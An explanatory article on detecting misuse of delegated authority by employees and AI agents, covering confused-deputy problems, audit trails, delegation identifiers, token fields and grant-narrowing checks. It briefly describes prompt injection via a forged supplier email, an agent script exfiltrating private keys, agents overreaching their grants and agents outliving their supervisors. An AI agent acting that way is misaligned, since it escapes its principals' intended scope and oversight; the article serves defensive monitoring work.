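# Detecting Anomalous Use of Delegated Authority by People and AI Agents

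## What is delegated authority, and when is its use anomalous?

Delegated authority is the right to act on someone else's behalf. A company lets an accountant pay its bills, a manager lets an assistant answer her mail, and a growing number of people let software do both. Delegation is necessary, but it makes abuse hard to spot because the abuser has real permission. Access controls won't stop a dishonest assistant from misusing the manager's mail, because they only check whether the rules allow an action, and the rules let the assistant use the mailbox. To catch the misuse, someone has to compare the assistant's behaviour with what is normal, or ask whether the assistant should have had the permission in the first place.

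AI agents raise the same problem at greater speed. An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes this process as a loop: the agent plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. Most methods for monitoring agents were first used to monitor employees, and the same terms apply to both.

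### The parts of a delegation

The principal is the person or organisation whose authority is being used. The delegate is the person, program or AI agent that acts with it. A grant is one act of giving authority to a delegate, and its scope is the set of actions, resources and purposes it covers, and for how long. (Security standards often use "principal" more loosely, for any party with an identity of its own.)

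In the mailbox case, the manager is the principal and the assistant is the delegate. Microsoft's *Manage permissions for recipients*, a guide to its Exchange mail server, describes separate permissions for reading and sending mail. "Full Access" lets a delegate open the mailbox and read or remove its contents, but not send from it. Sending requires another permission, which doesn't let the delegate read the mailbox. A manager who wants an assistant to handle all her correspondence must therefore grant both.

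Microsoft advises organisations that use Entra, its sign-in service, to keep at least two emergency accounts for when administrators cannot sign in normally, for instance because a phone network failure stops their login codes from arriving. The organisation is the principal, and the delegate is whichever administrator takes the account's key from the safe. These accounts permanently hold the powerful Global Administrator role, and Microsoft recommends exempting them from policies that could block a sign-in. The software lets them do nearly anything, so almost the only limit on their scope is the purpose set by the organisation's rules, which allow their use only in an emergency.

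When a user connects an AI agent to an email or bank account, the user is the principal, and the scope of the authority they delegate tends to be vague. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), an instruction such as "triage these tickets" states a goal, and no machine can check an action against it. The permission that the software enforces may let the agent send email without restricting the recipients or the task. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, treats it as a persistent governance problem that a system can stay within its technical permissions and still depart from what the principal meant. So a grant usually has two scopes, the one the principal had in mind and the one the software enforces, and a good deal of misuse consists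 of actions that the software permits but the principal did not intend.

Delegates also pass authority on to others, forming a delegation chain. In a well-designed chain, each grant is narrower than the one before. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which models delegation between agents on contract law, describes several ways to restrict a chain: a grant can apply only under a condition, such as in a certain region; limit how many times authority can be passed on; or require approval from several principals. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes the transfer of responsibility and accountability in its definition of delegation, so it matters who is at each link in the chain when something goes wrong.

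### The invoice example

Suppose a company employs someone in finance to pay approved invoices. The employee delegates this task to an AI agent. This payment agent delegates looking up suppliers' bank details to a second agent, the lookup agent, which has access to the company's supplier database. One morning the lookup agent changes a supplier's bank details. That afternoon the payment agent pays a genuine invoice from the supplier, for the right amount and on the due date, into the new account.

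The company delegates authority to the employee, the employee to the payment agent, and the payment agent to the lookup agent. No step breaks an access rule, because the lookup agent's credential allows writing as well as reading, and the payment goes to the account on file. But nobody who asked for a lookup meant to authorise an edit. Similarly, Surapani and colleagues say that an agent that retrieves documents for a summary should not inherit the right to change them. If the employee's grant had forbidden further delegation, and the software had enforced that, the lookup agent would have had no authority.

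It is also possible that nothing is wrong. Suppliers do change banks.

### Impersonation and explicit delegation

Whether anyone can reconstruct this chain depends on whose name appears on each action. In Exchange, a message the assistant sends under "Send As" appears to come from the manager alone, while one sent under "Send on Behalf" names both the assistant and the manager in the sender line. Microsoft notes that Exchange always applies "Send As" when an assistant holds both permissions, so carelessly adding that permission removes the assistant's name from the message.

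*RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard for exchanging access tokens, the signed data that software uses to prove its permissions, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. A delegate that impersonates a principal receives the principal's rights within some context and is indistinguishable from the principal there. In delegation proper, the delegate keeps a separate identity and is understood to be representing the principal. A delegation token can name both parties, with the user in one field and the current actor in another.

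Impersonation in this sense need not be dishonest. Jones and colleagues allow for it to be limited in scope or time, or even to a single use. But it obscures who acted. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, reports that agents often act as their users in a way that outside services cannot see, and that logs often record an agent's call exactly as they would the user's own. If the payment agent uses the employee's login, any statistical profile of the employee mixes the employee's activity with that of an agent that works all night. A shared emergency account similarly obscures which person acted, and Microsoft mentions individual emergency accounts as an alternative that promotes accountability.

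### Unusual, out of scope, malicious

People often conflate three judgements when they call a delegate's behaviour suspicious. An action is unusual if it departs from a baseline, a statistical description of what is normal for a person, agent or group. It is out of scope if the grant does not cover it. It is malicious if the person behind it means to harm the principal, or to profit at the principal's expense. An action can be any one of these without being the other two.

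An administrator who signs in with the emergency account during a real outage does something very unusual, perhaps for the first time in years, but the action is within scope and well meant. Microsoft advises sending an alert every time such an account is used, then having a team review whether the use was a planned drill, a real emergency or misuse.

Suppose a nurse works at a hospital where staff can override the normal access rules in an emergency. She uses the override every day to open her own patients' records because it is quicker than getting the access list corrected. This is outside the scope of an emergency permission, but she means no harm and her behaviour is normal for her ward. Similar use seems to be common. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital's patient-record system and found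 that staff used the exception mechanisms too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of all users, opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves. A baseline built from such logs would treat the override as routine, although these figures do not show how many of the overrides answered a real emergency.

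Malice alone is the hardest of the three to find. An assistant whose job is to read and sort all the manager's mail reads a message about a coming takeover, files it correctly, and tips off a friend that evening. The mailbox log contains only a permitted, expected action like hundreds of others, because the tip-off happened outside the mailbox.

Logs can show whether an action was unusual. Deciding whether it was out of scope also requires knowing what authority was granted, and determining intent usually requires an investigation. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* describes a medical centre whose monitoring system flagged 444 employees in seven months of 2018 for opening the records of patients they were not treating and had no permission to see. These flags are strong evidence of access outside the scope, but they don't show whether an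 employee acted out of curiosity, out of concern for a relative, or to steal information.

The goal of detection is to find misuse, which includes both out-of-scope and malicious use. An anomaly is only a reason to look for misuse. An organisation still has to decide whether habits like the nurse's count as misuse, and that choice can greatly change how much misuse it measures.

### Four sources of misuse

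The simplest source is a dishonest delegate. The employee in the invoice example might have told the lookup agent to enter a friend's account number. Such a person uses their own credential, probably from their usual desk, and may know what would look odd.

A second possibility is a stolen credential, where the delegate is honest and someone else is using the delegate's authority. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) lists this among the threats to multi-agent systems, describing an attacker who copies a token from an agent or tool and replays it from a different context. The change of context can reveal the theft, since a new machine or an unusual hour may differ from the baseline even when each request looks normal.

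Misuse can also be an honest mistake, or overreach by a delegate trying to be helpful. The lookup agent might try to correct the database by replacing a current account number with an old one from a scanned invoice. Human delegates make such mistakes too, but Bucci and Lu argue that vague grants are riskier with machines, because an automated system acts as far as its rules permit, while a person unsure of the limits can ask or decline to act.

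The last source is a delegate that someone tricks into using its authority for their own ends. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) named this problem and illustrated it with what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to the file and let it overwrite the billing records.

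Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse the billing file's name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and the list of forbidden names would need changing whenever someone added another. The underlying fault was that the compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and could not specify which it was using for a given write. Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. To direct output to the billing file, the user would have had to supply a capability for it, which the user did not have.

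For AI agents, *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) puts the condition in symbols. Let *R* be the set of permitted pairs of party and resource. A confused deputy occurs when an agent accesses a resource for a user and

(user, resource) ∉ *R*, but (agent, resource) ∈ *R*.

In its example, a user asks an agent to show all employee salaries. The user has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, and it shows the salaries.

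The invoice example fits this definition if the finance employee has no right to edit supplier records. But suppose the employee does have that right, and the lookup agent made the change because of a line hidden in a forged supplier email. This is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions planted in the material it reads. The formal condition is not met, because the user could have made the edit, but an outsider still influenced how the company's authority was used. Surapani and colleagues therefore class prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which an agent acts on untrusted content with the human user's authority. This broader reading is more useful for detection because it covers cases where the credential is valid, the machine is the usual one and every permission checks out. In those cases, the clearest sign of trouble may be the origin of the instruction.

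### Counting hits and misses

A detection method can flag legitimate actions and miss misuse. In an invented example, a company reviews 10,000 changes to supplier records, of which 20 are misuse.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misuse | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Legitimate | 499 | 9,481 | 9,980 |
| Total | 515 | 9,485 | 10,000 |

Four ratios describe the result:

- The base rate is the share of all examined cases that really are misuse: 20 / 10,000, or 0.2%.
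- Recall is the share of misuse cases that the method flags: 16 / 20, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that it flags: 499 / 9,980, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are misuse: 16 / 515, or about 3%.

The last two are easy to mix up. Even with a false-positive rate of 5%, about 97% of the flags in this table are false alarms, because legitimate changes are so much more common than misuse. Recall is hard to measure outside an experiment, where nobody would know about the four missed cases. A company can calculate it only by investigating a good sample of what the method did not flag, or by planting its own test cases.

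Three kinds of safeguard apply to the changed bank details. Behavioural analysis flags recorded actions that depart from a baseline, and could pick out the lookup agent's first edit after months of reading. Delegation review examines the permissions granted, and could have found that the agent had unnecessary write access before it changed anything. Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that no single party can complete it. Here, it would hold the payment until a second person had confirmed the new account with the supplier, whether or not anyone had noticed the change.

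## What must be recorded before misuse of a delegation can be seen?

Suppose the company in the invoice example learns that its supplier never changed banks. It must then find out how the lookup agent came to edit the record. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, lists what a record of an action should show: who requested it, which agent planned it, which agent carried it out, with which tool, under whose authority and against which rules. Ordinary records include some of this information, but rarely whose authority the agent acted under. Without that, misuse is also harder to detect before anyone complains, because an action is out of scope only in relation to a particular grant of authority.

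### What logs and traces contain

An audit log lists events, and each entry typically gives the actor, action, resource, outcome and time. For example, an entry might show that the lookup agent successfully changed a supplier's bank details at 9:14. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) observe that such logs typically contain entries like "payment executed" with no clear link to what the user wanted, who approved the payment or how the agent got its authority.

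When one program calls another, an execution trace also records which call triggered which, and it gives every call in the chain the same trace number. Engineers mostly use traces to find out why something was slow or failed. In the invoice example, a trace could show that a request from the payment agent triggered the lookup agent's work that morning.

But that still doesn't identify the grant, because one grant can cover actions with no causal link between them, as when an agent searches several systems in parallel or retries a failed step an hour later. A chain of calls can also run across several grants, as it does whenever the payment agent calls the lookup agent. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, conclude that no system can safely treat "same trace" as "same unit of accountability".

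Surapani and colleagues call the result an attribution gap. Every agent in the chain has a valid identity, yet nobody can trace the last action back to a task that a human authorised. Kühlewind and Birkholz give a consumer example in which a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents was at fault, and so doesn't know whom to ask for a refund.

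An agent's own log can be incomplete even about what happened. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentSpy* that such a log records nothing smaller than a single action by the agent. If the agent runs a script that reads the user's private keys and uploads them, the log contains the command that started the script, but not the files it read or the server it contacted. Their system runs outside the agent and records the operating-system calls and network traffic of every program the agent starts, with no significant slowdown in their measurements. This gives a much fuller account of events but does not include the grant of authority, since a request to open a file looks the same whoever authorised it.

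### Six events and two grants

Mishra and Sharad prove that it is impossible in general to work out afterwards, even from a detailed log, which grant each action was made under. In their example, one agent holds two grants over the same period and performs six actions in Google Drive, the chat service Slack and the wiki Confluence. The actions belong to two traces, A and B. The last two columns of the table show two ways of assigning the actions to the grants.

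| Event | Action | Trace | Grouped by trace | Reads apart from writes |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read in Drive | A | Grant 1 | Grant 1 |
| 2 | Read in Slack | B | Grant 2 | Grant 1 |
| 3 | Read in Drive | A | Grant 1 | Grant 1 |
| 4 | Read in Confluence | B | Grant 2 | Grant 1 |
| 5 | Post in Slack | B | Grant 2 | Grant 2 |
| 6 | Write in Drive | A | Grant 1 | Grant 2 |

(Mishra and Sharad's own alternative groups events by tool. The three Drive events are also the three events in trace A, so that produces the same split as grouping by trace. Separating reads from writes gives a different one.)

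Both assignments fit the log, but one can imply misuse while the other does not. Suppose grant 1 allowed only reading, while grant 2 also allowed writing. If the grants follow the traces, the agent exceeded grant 1 when it wrote to Drive. If all the reads belong to grant 1 and all the writes to grant 2, the agent stayed within both grants.

The general proof takes a set *E* of at least two events and two grants, *d*₁ and *d*₂. Choose two different subsets of *E*, called *S* and *S′*, neither of them empty and neither containing every event. In one possible history, the events in *S* happened under *d*₁ and the rest under *d*₂. In another, the events in *S′* happened under *d*₁ and the rest under *d*₂. Logging and tracing amount to a function *F* that keeps the events, their attributes and their causal links, but drops the assignment to grants:

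*F*(events, causes, attributes, assignment) = (events, causes, attributes).

*F* gives the same output for both histories, so no method can recover the true one from that output alone. Six events can be assigned to the two grants in 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways if each grant covers at least one event.

The proof depends on the assumption that nothing in the log encodes the grant. If a company issues a separate credential for every grant and logs which credential each action used, the assumption is false and the difficulty disappears. The proof also does not show that all 62 assignments are equally plausible. An investigator could often make a good guess from timing, or from what each grant was for.

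Guessing from the scope of the grants can hide misuse, though, because investigators naturally assign each action to whichever grant permits it. They would assign the write in Drive, for example, to the grant that allows writing. Investigators who do this consistently are assuming that the agent stayed within its grants, so they will rarely find that it exceeded one.

### Recording the grant at the time

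To remedy this, Mishra and Sharad record the grant when the action happens. They put a gateway, software that handles tool calls, between the agents and their tools. For each grant, the gateway creates a delegation identifier tied to an authenticated principal and a time of issue, and attaches it to every call made under the grant. The gateway monitors calls without blocking them and doesn't need to read prompts or documents.

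When a delegate passes authority on, the new grant is given its own identifier and keeps its parent's. In the invoice example, the employee's grant to the payment agent is the parent of the payment agent's grant to the lookup agent. A search for all actions under the employee's grant and its descendants would therefore return the change of bank details, even though a different agent made it in a separate process.

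The gateway also translates each tool's terms into a shared vocabulary. "Update", "commit" and "edit" all become "write", while adding a collaborator and creating a public link both become "share". Optional labels show how sensitive a resource is and whether an action sent something outside the organisation. An analyst can then find what a grant was used to share externally without writing a separate query for each tool. Mishra and Sharad also sketch a detector for grants whose use widens while their scope stays the same.

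If a call reaches the gateway with no grant attached, the gateway marks the grant as unknown. An empty field could mean either that a person acted directly, without delegation, or that part of the record went missing. *AID-Guard* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, similarly requires that missing evidence be reported as incomplete and never treated as proof that nothing happened.

A false entry in the audit record is worse than a missing one. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a shared workspace whose software reported success even when it had failed to tie a user's session to the workspace. Users kept working, believing that the workspace's restrictions applied to them, and the audit record showed a delegation that did not exist. The fix was to deny access whenever the software could not tie the session to the workspace.

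The identifier must also come from the gateway, not the agent, because a compromised agent could attribute its actions to someone else's harmless grant. Even genuine records can mislead if they aren't securely linked. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* (Bucci, Caballero and Karp) describes a system that signed the permission and the request as separate documents. An attacker attached a different request to a valid permission. A single signature covering both documents fixed the vulnerability.

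Many systems already attach a session number to each event, but this cannot replace a delegation identifier because it identifies only one run of a program. The payment agent and the lookup agent run separately and have different session numbers, and if the payment agent fails and restarts, its one grant is spread over two sessions. A session number also does not show that the lookup agent got its authority from the payment agent. Mishra and Sharad argue that adding a "delegation_id" field to existing traces would also need rules on who may issue identifiers and how a new grant links to its parent.

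An auditor who knows which grant was used also needs to know what it allowed at that moment. The lookup agent's edit at 9:14 is within scope if a manager approved write access at 9:10, but not if the approval came at 9:20. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore propose separate records for conversations with the user, for actions, for delegations and for every change in what an agent may do, including approvals, expiry and revocation. An auditor could replay the changes to find what the agent was allowed to do at any time. They also want the user's software, the agent and the outside service each to keep records, so that nobody has to rely on the agent's own account. This approach fails if a service refuses to record what happened, or if all the parties collude.

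Linking records reduces privacy, because an identifier that lets an auditor follow a grant across services also lets those services link a user's activities across them. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifier so that only the auditor can read it, or giving each service a different one where the services don't need to match their records.

### How much the gateway helps

Mishra and Sharad tested reconstruction on a synthetic population of 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, with a million files and between three and seven tools. They simulated three workflows, 3,000 times each. In the parallel workflow, an agent reads from several tools at once and then combines the results. In the multi-agent workflow, agents pass parts of the task to other agents. In the retry workflow, an agent repeatedly fails, backtracks and tries something else. They gave trace numbers to only 60–80% of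 events, to imitate patchy tracing in real organisations.

The methods compared with the gateway had to infer the grants. The trace method grouped events by trace number, or by session number if there was no trace number. The time-window method grouped events within a few seconds or minutes of each other. The hybrid method combined traces, sessions and time windows with the user, agent and tool. Mishra and Sharad consider the hybrid method close to current practice in security monitoring.

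The table shows the median number of groupings that fitted the evidence, and the share of a grant's actions that each method recovered. The figure in brackets is the 5th percentile, so for one grant in twenty the method recovered that share or less.

| Workflow | Measure | Trace | Time window | Hybrid |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Parallel | Possible groupings | 1 | 169 | 1,543 |
| Parallel | Actions recovered | 6% (3%) | 100% (79%) | 100% (100%) |
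| Multi-agent | Possible groupings | 1 | 10,856 | 107,718 |
| Multi-agent | Actions recovered | 100% (50%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Retry | Possible groupings | 1 | 130 | 1,107 |
| Retry | Actions recovered | 4% (3%) | 100% (68%) | 100% (100%) |

(The paper's discussion credits the 10,856 groupings to the trace method and the 79% to the hybrid, which contradicts its own results table.)

The trace method gave unambiguous results, but they were mostly wrong. In the parallel and retry workflows, it produced a single grouping that typically missed about 95% of a grant's actions, because a typical grant there left 35 or 55 unconnected pieces of trace. It did well in the multi-agent workflow only because each grant left one connected trace, which Mishra and Sharad call a coincidence. This coincidence also makes the simulation a weak test of reconstruction across agents, where traces would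 often break up in practice.

The hybrid method's perfect scores mean that it found all of each grant's actions, but they don't measure how many unrelated actions it included. A method that put a whole day's events in one group would also score 100%. Mishra and Sharad don't report how many actions were wrongly included, so the results cannot show how useful the hybrid's groups would be to an investigator.

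With the gateway, only one grouping is possible and recovery is 100%, but the experiment's design guarantees this result because the gateway attaches the identifiers and the researchers used its record as the correct answer. The experiment measures how badly the alternatives do. The gateway's perfect score applies only to actions that pass through it, and each call in the simulation had an 80% chance of doing so.

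A dishonest employee could therefore bypass the gateway by calling a service directly or using a personal device. If an organisation forces all traffic to certain tools through the gateway, a missing record for one of those tools is suspicious. Otherwise, the organisation has to treat activity outside the gateway as unknown. Someone could also stay inside the system and split a job into many small grants, such as ten that each allow access to one sensitive document and an eleventh that allows the results to be shared. No single grant would look alarming, but since every identifier leads back to a principal, an analyst could still review everything done under that person's grants.

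The overhead figures come from a separate test deployment with real tool calls and about 70,000 events. The average record grew by 247 bytes, from 341 to 588, and the gateway added less than 0.3 milliseconds to a call at the 95th percentile. Mishra and Sharad expect both figures to rise at production scale. Queries ran no faster, but they were simpler to write. By their count, answering a question about a grant takes 1 to 3 operations with the gateway's records, compared with 6 to 14 when an analyst must join several logs, match up identities and guess where one task ends and the next begins. They did not time analysts answering these questions.

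### Tokens that name both parties

Beyond the reach of an organisation's gateway, what a service can log about a request depends largely on the access token that comes with it. In the token-exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, the "sub" field (for subject) names the user and the "act" field names the current actor. One "act" can sit inside another to show a chain, with the current actor outermost. When the lookup agent contacts the supplier database, the relevant part of its token might be:

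```
{
  "sub": "employee@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "lookup-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "payment-agent" }
  }
}
```

The database can now log all three names beside the change of bank details. It can also allow the employee to edit supplier records but block the lookup agent from doing so, even when the agent is working for the employee. The standard does not let the database base that decision on the payment agent, because earlier actors in the chain are included for information only.

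Without the "act" field, the log would name only the employee, who would have trouble proving that an agent made the change. South recommends the field for this reason. But the field can easily be missing, because software that requests a token under the standard must prove whose authority it wants to use but need not prove the actor's identity. If it omits that second proof, the result can only be impersonation.

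Forwarding tokens carelessly can also hide who acted. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools, forbids "token passthrough", in which a tool server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it without proper checks. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) gives as one reason that the server could not tell its clients apart.

Other systems infer the actor from a third field, "client_id", which identifies the registered application. McGuinness (2026) warns in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a proposal to the IETF, that this inference fails when several agents operate behind one registration. Those agents in effect share an account, so the field can't show which of them acted.

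A token that names everyone in the delegation may still not identify the grant. Suppose the employee gives the payment agent one grant to pay suppliers and another to reimburse staff. Tokens issued under the two grants could have identical "sub" and "act" fields, so the database would also have to record the delegation identifier.

### Shared accounts and lent passwords

People created the same gaps long before AI agents existed. If five clerks share one login, the log records the account's name but not which clerk used it. Mishra and Sharad's proof also applies with clerks in place of grants, since any division of the entries among the five would be consistent with the log. A manager could compare the entries with the shift rota, but that is guesswork, much like the time-window method. For an emergency account whose key is kept in a safe, a sign-out sheet would serve the same purpose as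 the gateway if everyone fills it in.

A lent password is more misleading because it puts a specific wrong name in the log. If an assistant signs in with the manager's password, every action appears to be the manager's. Forbidding password lending may not stop it. Bucci and colleagues argue that delegates who are prevented from passing on authority share credentials instead, and then hand over more authority than the task requires because they have no way to limit it. If so, a ban is more likely to work where the software offers a narrower alternative, such as Exchange's permission to send on a manager's behalf.

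Individual accounts solve only part of the problem. An employee who covers for a colleague on leave may use one login to act under two grants, and an ordinary log will not show which grant each action fell under.

Wrong names in a log can do great harm when people treat the log as proof. The British Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters, who ran its branches, over shortfalls that appeared in Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Many of them reported entries that appeared while the branch was closed and nobody could reach a terminal. A document published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) explains one way this could happen. When Horizon corrected certain errors by reversing a transaction, it could record the reversal under the ID of the user who had entered the original.

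Staff outside the branches could also change the accounts. Computer Weekly reports that a man named Rudkin told it in 2014 that he had watched Fujitsu employees access subpostmasters' accounts remotely. In 2015, the Post Office assured a parliamentary committee that neither it nor Fujitsu could edit a branch's recorded transactions. It did not admit that this was possible until a High Court case in 2019.

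## How are suspicious grants and delegation chains found?

Action logs show misuse only after it has happened. A company that examined the grants themselves could have noticed the lookup agent's unnecessary edit permission before the agent used it.

### Drawing the grants as a graph

A company can examine many grants together by drawing them as a graph. Principals, delegates and resources are points, and each grant is an arrow. The chain in the invoice example becomes a line of arrows from the company to the supplier database. Each arrow can be labeled with the grant's scope, its start and end times, and the name of whoever approved it.

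*Overlaying Governance* uses such a graph to decide what agents may do. The graph includes each session, or live run of an agent, and the part of the organisation it works in. An agent may open a folder only if it has a session in the folder's part of the organisation and holds authority, directly or through other agents, from someone who may open the folder. In the paper's example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour. When the hour ends, the agent no longer holds Bob's authority and loses access, and nobody has to edit the folder's permissions.

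A reviewer can search the same graph to find, for instance, which agents can still reach Bob's health records and through whom. A list of permissions sorted by account would not show this, because an agent's access may depend on several grants made by different parties. The graph leaves out anything that nobody recorded, so it has no arrow for an assistant who borrows the manager's password.

### Warning signs

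The table lists seven things to look for, with an innocent explanation of each.

| Warning sign | In the invoice example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope wider than the parent grant | The lookup agent can edit supplier records, but the payment agent can only read them | The database team gave the lookup agent a separate grant |
| Unusually long chain or many delegates | The payment agent starts fifty lookup agents | Hundreds of invoices fall due at the end of the month |
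| Delegate outside the usual group | Someone in marketing gets permission to edit supplier records | They are covering for a colleague on leave |
| Grant made just before a sensitive action | The edit permission appears at 9:10 and the edit at 9:14 | The company grants permissions only when someone needs them |
| Approval within seconds | A manager approves the edit permission two seconds after the request | They had already discussed it by phone |
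| Grant unused for months | The lookup agent has never used its edit permission | The permission is for a yearly clean-up of the records |
| Delegate still running after its supervisor stops | The lookup agent keeps working after the payment agent shuts down | Another agent also relies on it |

Ordinary work produces all seven signs, so each is weak evidence by itself. Some even result from good security. For example, granting permissions only when someone needs them is safer than leaving them in place all year, but then every sensitive action comes soon after a grant.

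Mishra and Sharad suggest watching for a principal who issues an unusual number of short-lived grants, who may be trying to split up a suspicious job, but a careful designer also issues many short, narrow grants. There is no general threshold for chain length or number of delegates. Mishra and Sharad's simulation gave each agent an average of two to five delegates and used chains of up to four levels, but they chose those figures to stress-test the methods, not to describe real organisations. A company would have to measure its own delegation chains to set a threshold.

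To know which delegates are unusual, a company must know who normally holds a permission. A dissertation by Kern (2026) infers this from the history of role changes, because the current list of permissions includes past mistakes. When people move between departments, the history shows which roles they gain and lose around the same time. An algorithm uses many such moves to derive rules about which people rarely hold which roles. At a pharmaceutical technology company with 35,559 digital identities, 1,157 role assignments contradicted 20 rules that each had a confidence of at least 95%. The company's experts reviewed a selection of these assignments and confirmed that it included roles that were likely excessive. Checking them all would have taken too much work, so the method's precision is unknown. The method would also miss a mistake that the company makes consistently, such as giving everyone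 who joins a department a role that they don't need.

Finding unused grants requires records of use. Kern notes that companies often lack such logs, and that regulations may restrict how they are used because they allow surveillance of staff. Even with good logs, someone must decide how long a grant can go unused before it counts as suspicious. A permission for closing the annual accounts goes unused for most of the year, and an emergency account may go unused for several years.

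The most familiar orphaned grant is a former employee's account that still works. Security Magazine's *Only 34% of organizations revoke system access to employees* (2021) reports a study by the Identity Defined Security Alliance, a nonprofit, in which only about a third of organisations removed access on the day an employee left. Agents leave orphaned grants too. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that a delegated agent can continue after its parent has changed the plan. Stopping the payment agent does not necessarily stop the lookup agent, which runs separately with its own credential.

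In the graph, an orphan is a running delegate with no unbroken path of valid grants back to a principal. Checking for this path is better than checking whether the supervisor has stopped, because several supervisors may share one agent. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that applies this idea to revocation. When someone removes one grant, a shared agent keeps its access as long as another independent path remains.

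### Detecting wider use of an unchanged grant

A grant may show none of these signs and still be a cause for concern, because the delegate has begun to use it in new ways. Mishra and Sharad sketch a detector for this. Using delegation identifiers, it collects every action taken under a grant *d* and the grants descended from it, and reduces each action to four labels:

Env(*d*) = the set of all (tool, action, resource class, sensitivity) combinations seen under *d* and its descendants.

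They call this set the grant's envelope. The early period of use provides a baseline envelope, Env₀. The detector flags the grant if

1. Env(*d*) contains a high-impact combination that is not in Env₀, and
2. no new approval covers that combination.

Examples of high-impact actions are sharing something outside the organisation and writing to a sensitive class of resource. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to summarise the quarter's sales. The agent reads the sales spreadsheet and searches the customer database, which are both plausible steps for this task. It then reads a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown in a widely read chat channel.

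For the lookup agent, the envelope after three months might contain one combination:

(supplier database, read, bank details, confidential).

The edit at 9:14 adds another:

(supplier database, write, bank details, confidential).

The detector flags the grant hours before the payment because the combination is new, high-impact and unapproved. It would not flag the payment itself that afternoon, because the payment agent pays invoices every day.

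The result depends on which grant the company examines. The envelope of the employee's grant to the payment agent includes the actions of every agent further down the chain. If one of those agents registers new suppliers and enters their bank details each week, the lookup agent's edit adds nothing new to that envelope and stands out only in the envelope of the lookup agent's own grant.

Suppose the supplier really did change banks. The employee phoned to confirm the new account, then told the agents to update the record. The employee had the right to do this, but nobody logged a separate approval. The four labels are the same as in the fraud, so the detector flags the grant. If a reviewer clears the alarm by adding the combination to the baseline, the detector will also fail to flag the next edit of bank details, even if it is fraudulent.

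The sketch also handles the timing of approvals oddly. It checks for an approval recorded after the new kind of use. Read literally, this means an approval at 9:20 would clear the 9:14 edit, but one at 9:10 would not. Mishra and Sharad did not measure how much misuse the detector finds or how many false alarms it raises.

### Checking that authority only narrows

The first warning sign in the table, a scope wider than the parent grant, differs from the others in that software can check it exactly and refuse the grant. Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, sets out a Delegation Chain Calculus, a set of seven rules for chains of agents in government. Let σᵢ be the set of actions that the *i*-th grant in a chain permits. The narrowing rule is

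σᵢ₊₁ ⊆ σᵢ,

which means that every action in a new grant must also be in the one before it. An agent that wants to delegate has to ask a central service, which compares the two sets and signs the new grant only if it passes. Tools reject grants without that signature, so an agent can't write its own.

In the invoice example, the three scopes might be:

- employee: {read suppliers, edit suppliers, pay invoices}
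- payment agent: {read suppliers, pay invoices}
- lookup agent: {read suppliers, edit suppliers}

The service would refuse the lookup agent's grant because the payment agent's scope doesn't include "edit suppliers". But if the employee had carelessly given the payment agent all three permissions, the same grant would pass. The rule prevents authority from growing along the chain, but a delegate can still receive more than the task needs and pass on everything it has.

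Patil used a model checker, a program that explores every state a formal description of a system can reach. The larger of two models had 2,744,789 states, and none violated narrowing or the five other modelled rules. This is good evidence that the design is sound within the limits of the model, but the code could still contain a mistake. Patil also built a prototype of about 350 lines. In tests, it blocked all 150 attacks and none of the 366 legitimate tasks.

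That perfect score is little evidence that narrowing works, however, because Patil designed those attacks to be caught by other checks, on an agent's stated purpose, its calls to outside services and its outputs. A separate set of results is more relevant: all 48 adversarial attempts against narrowing and three other rules failed. Patil acknowledges that the same person designed the benchmark and the defence, and that tests by outsiders would be stronger evidence. The defence also depends on the central service, because anyone who took it over could sign any grant.

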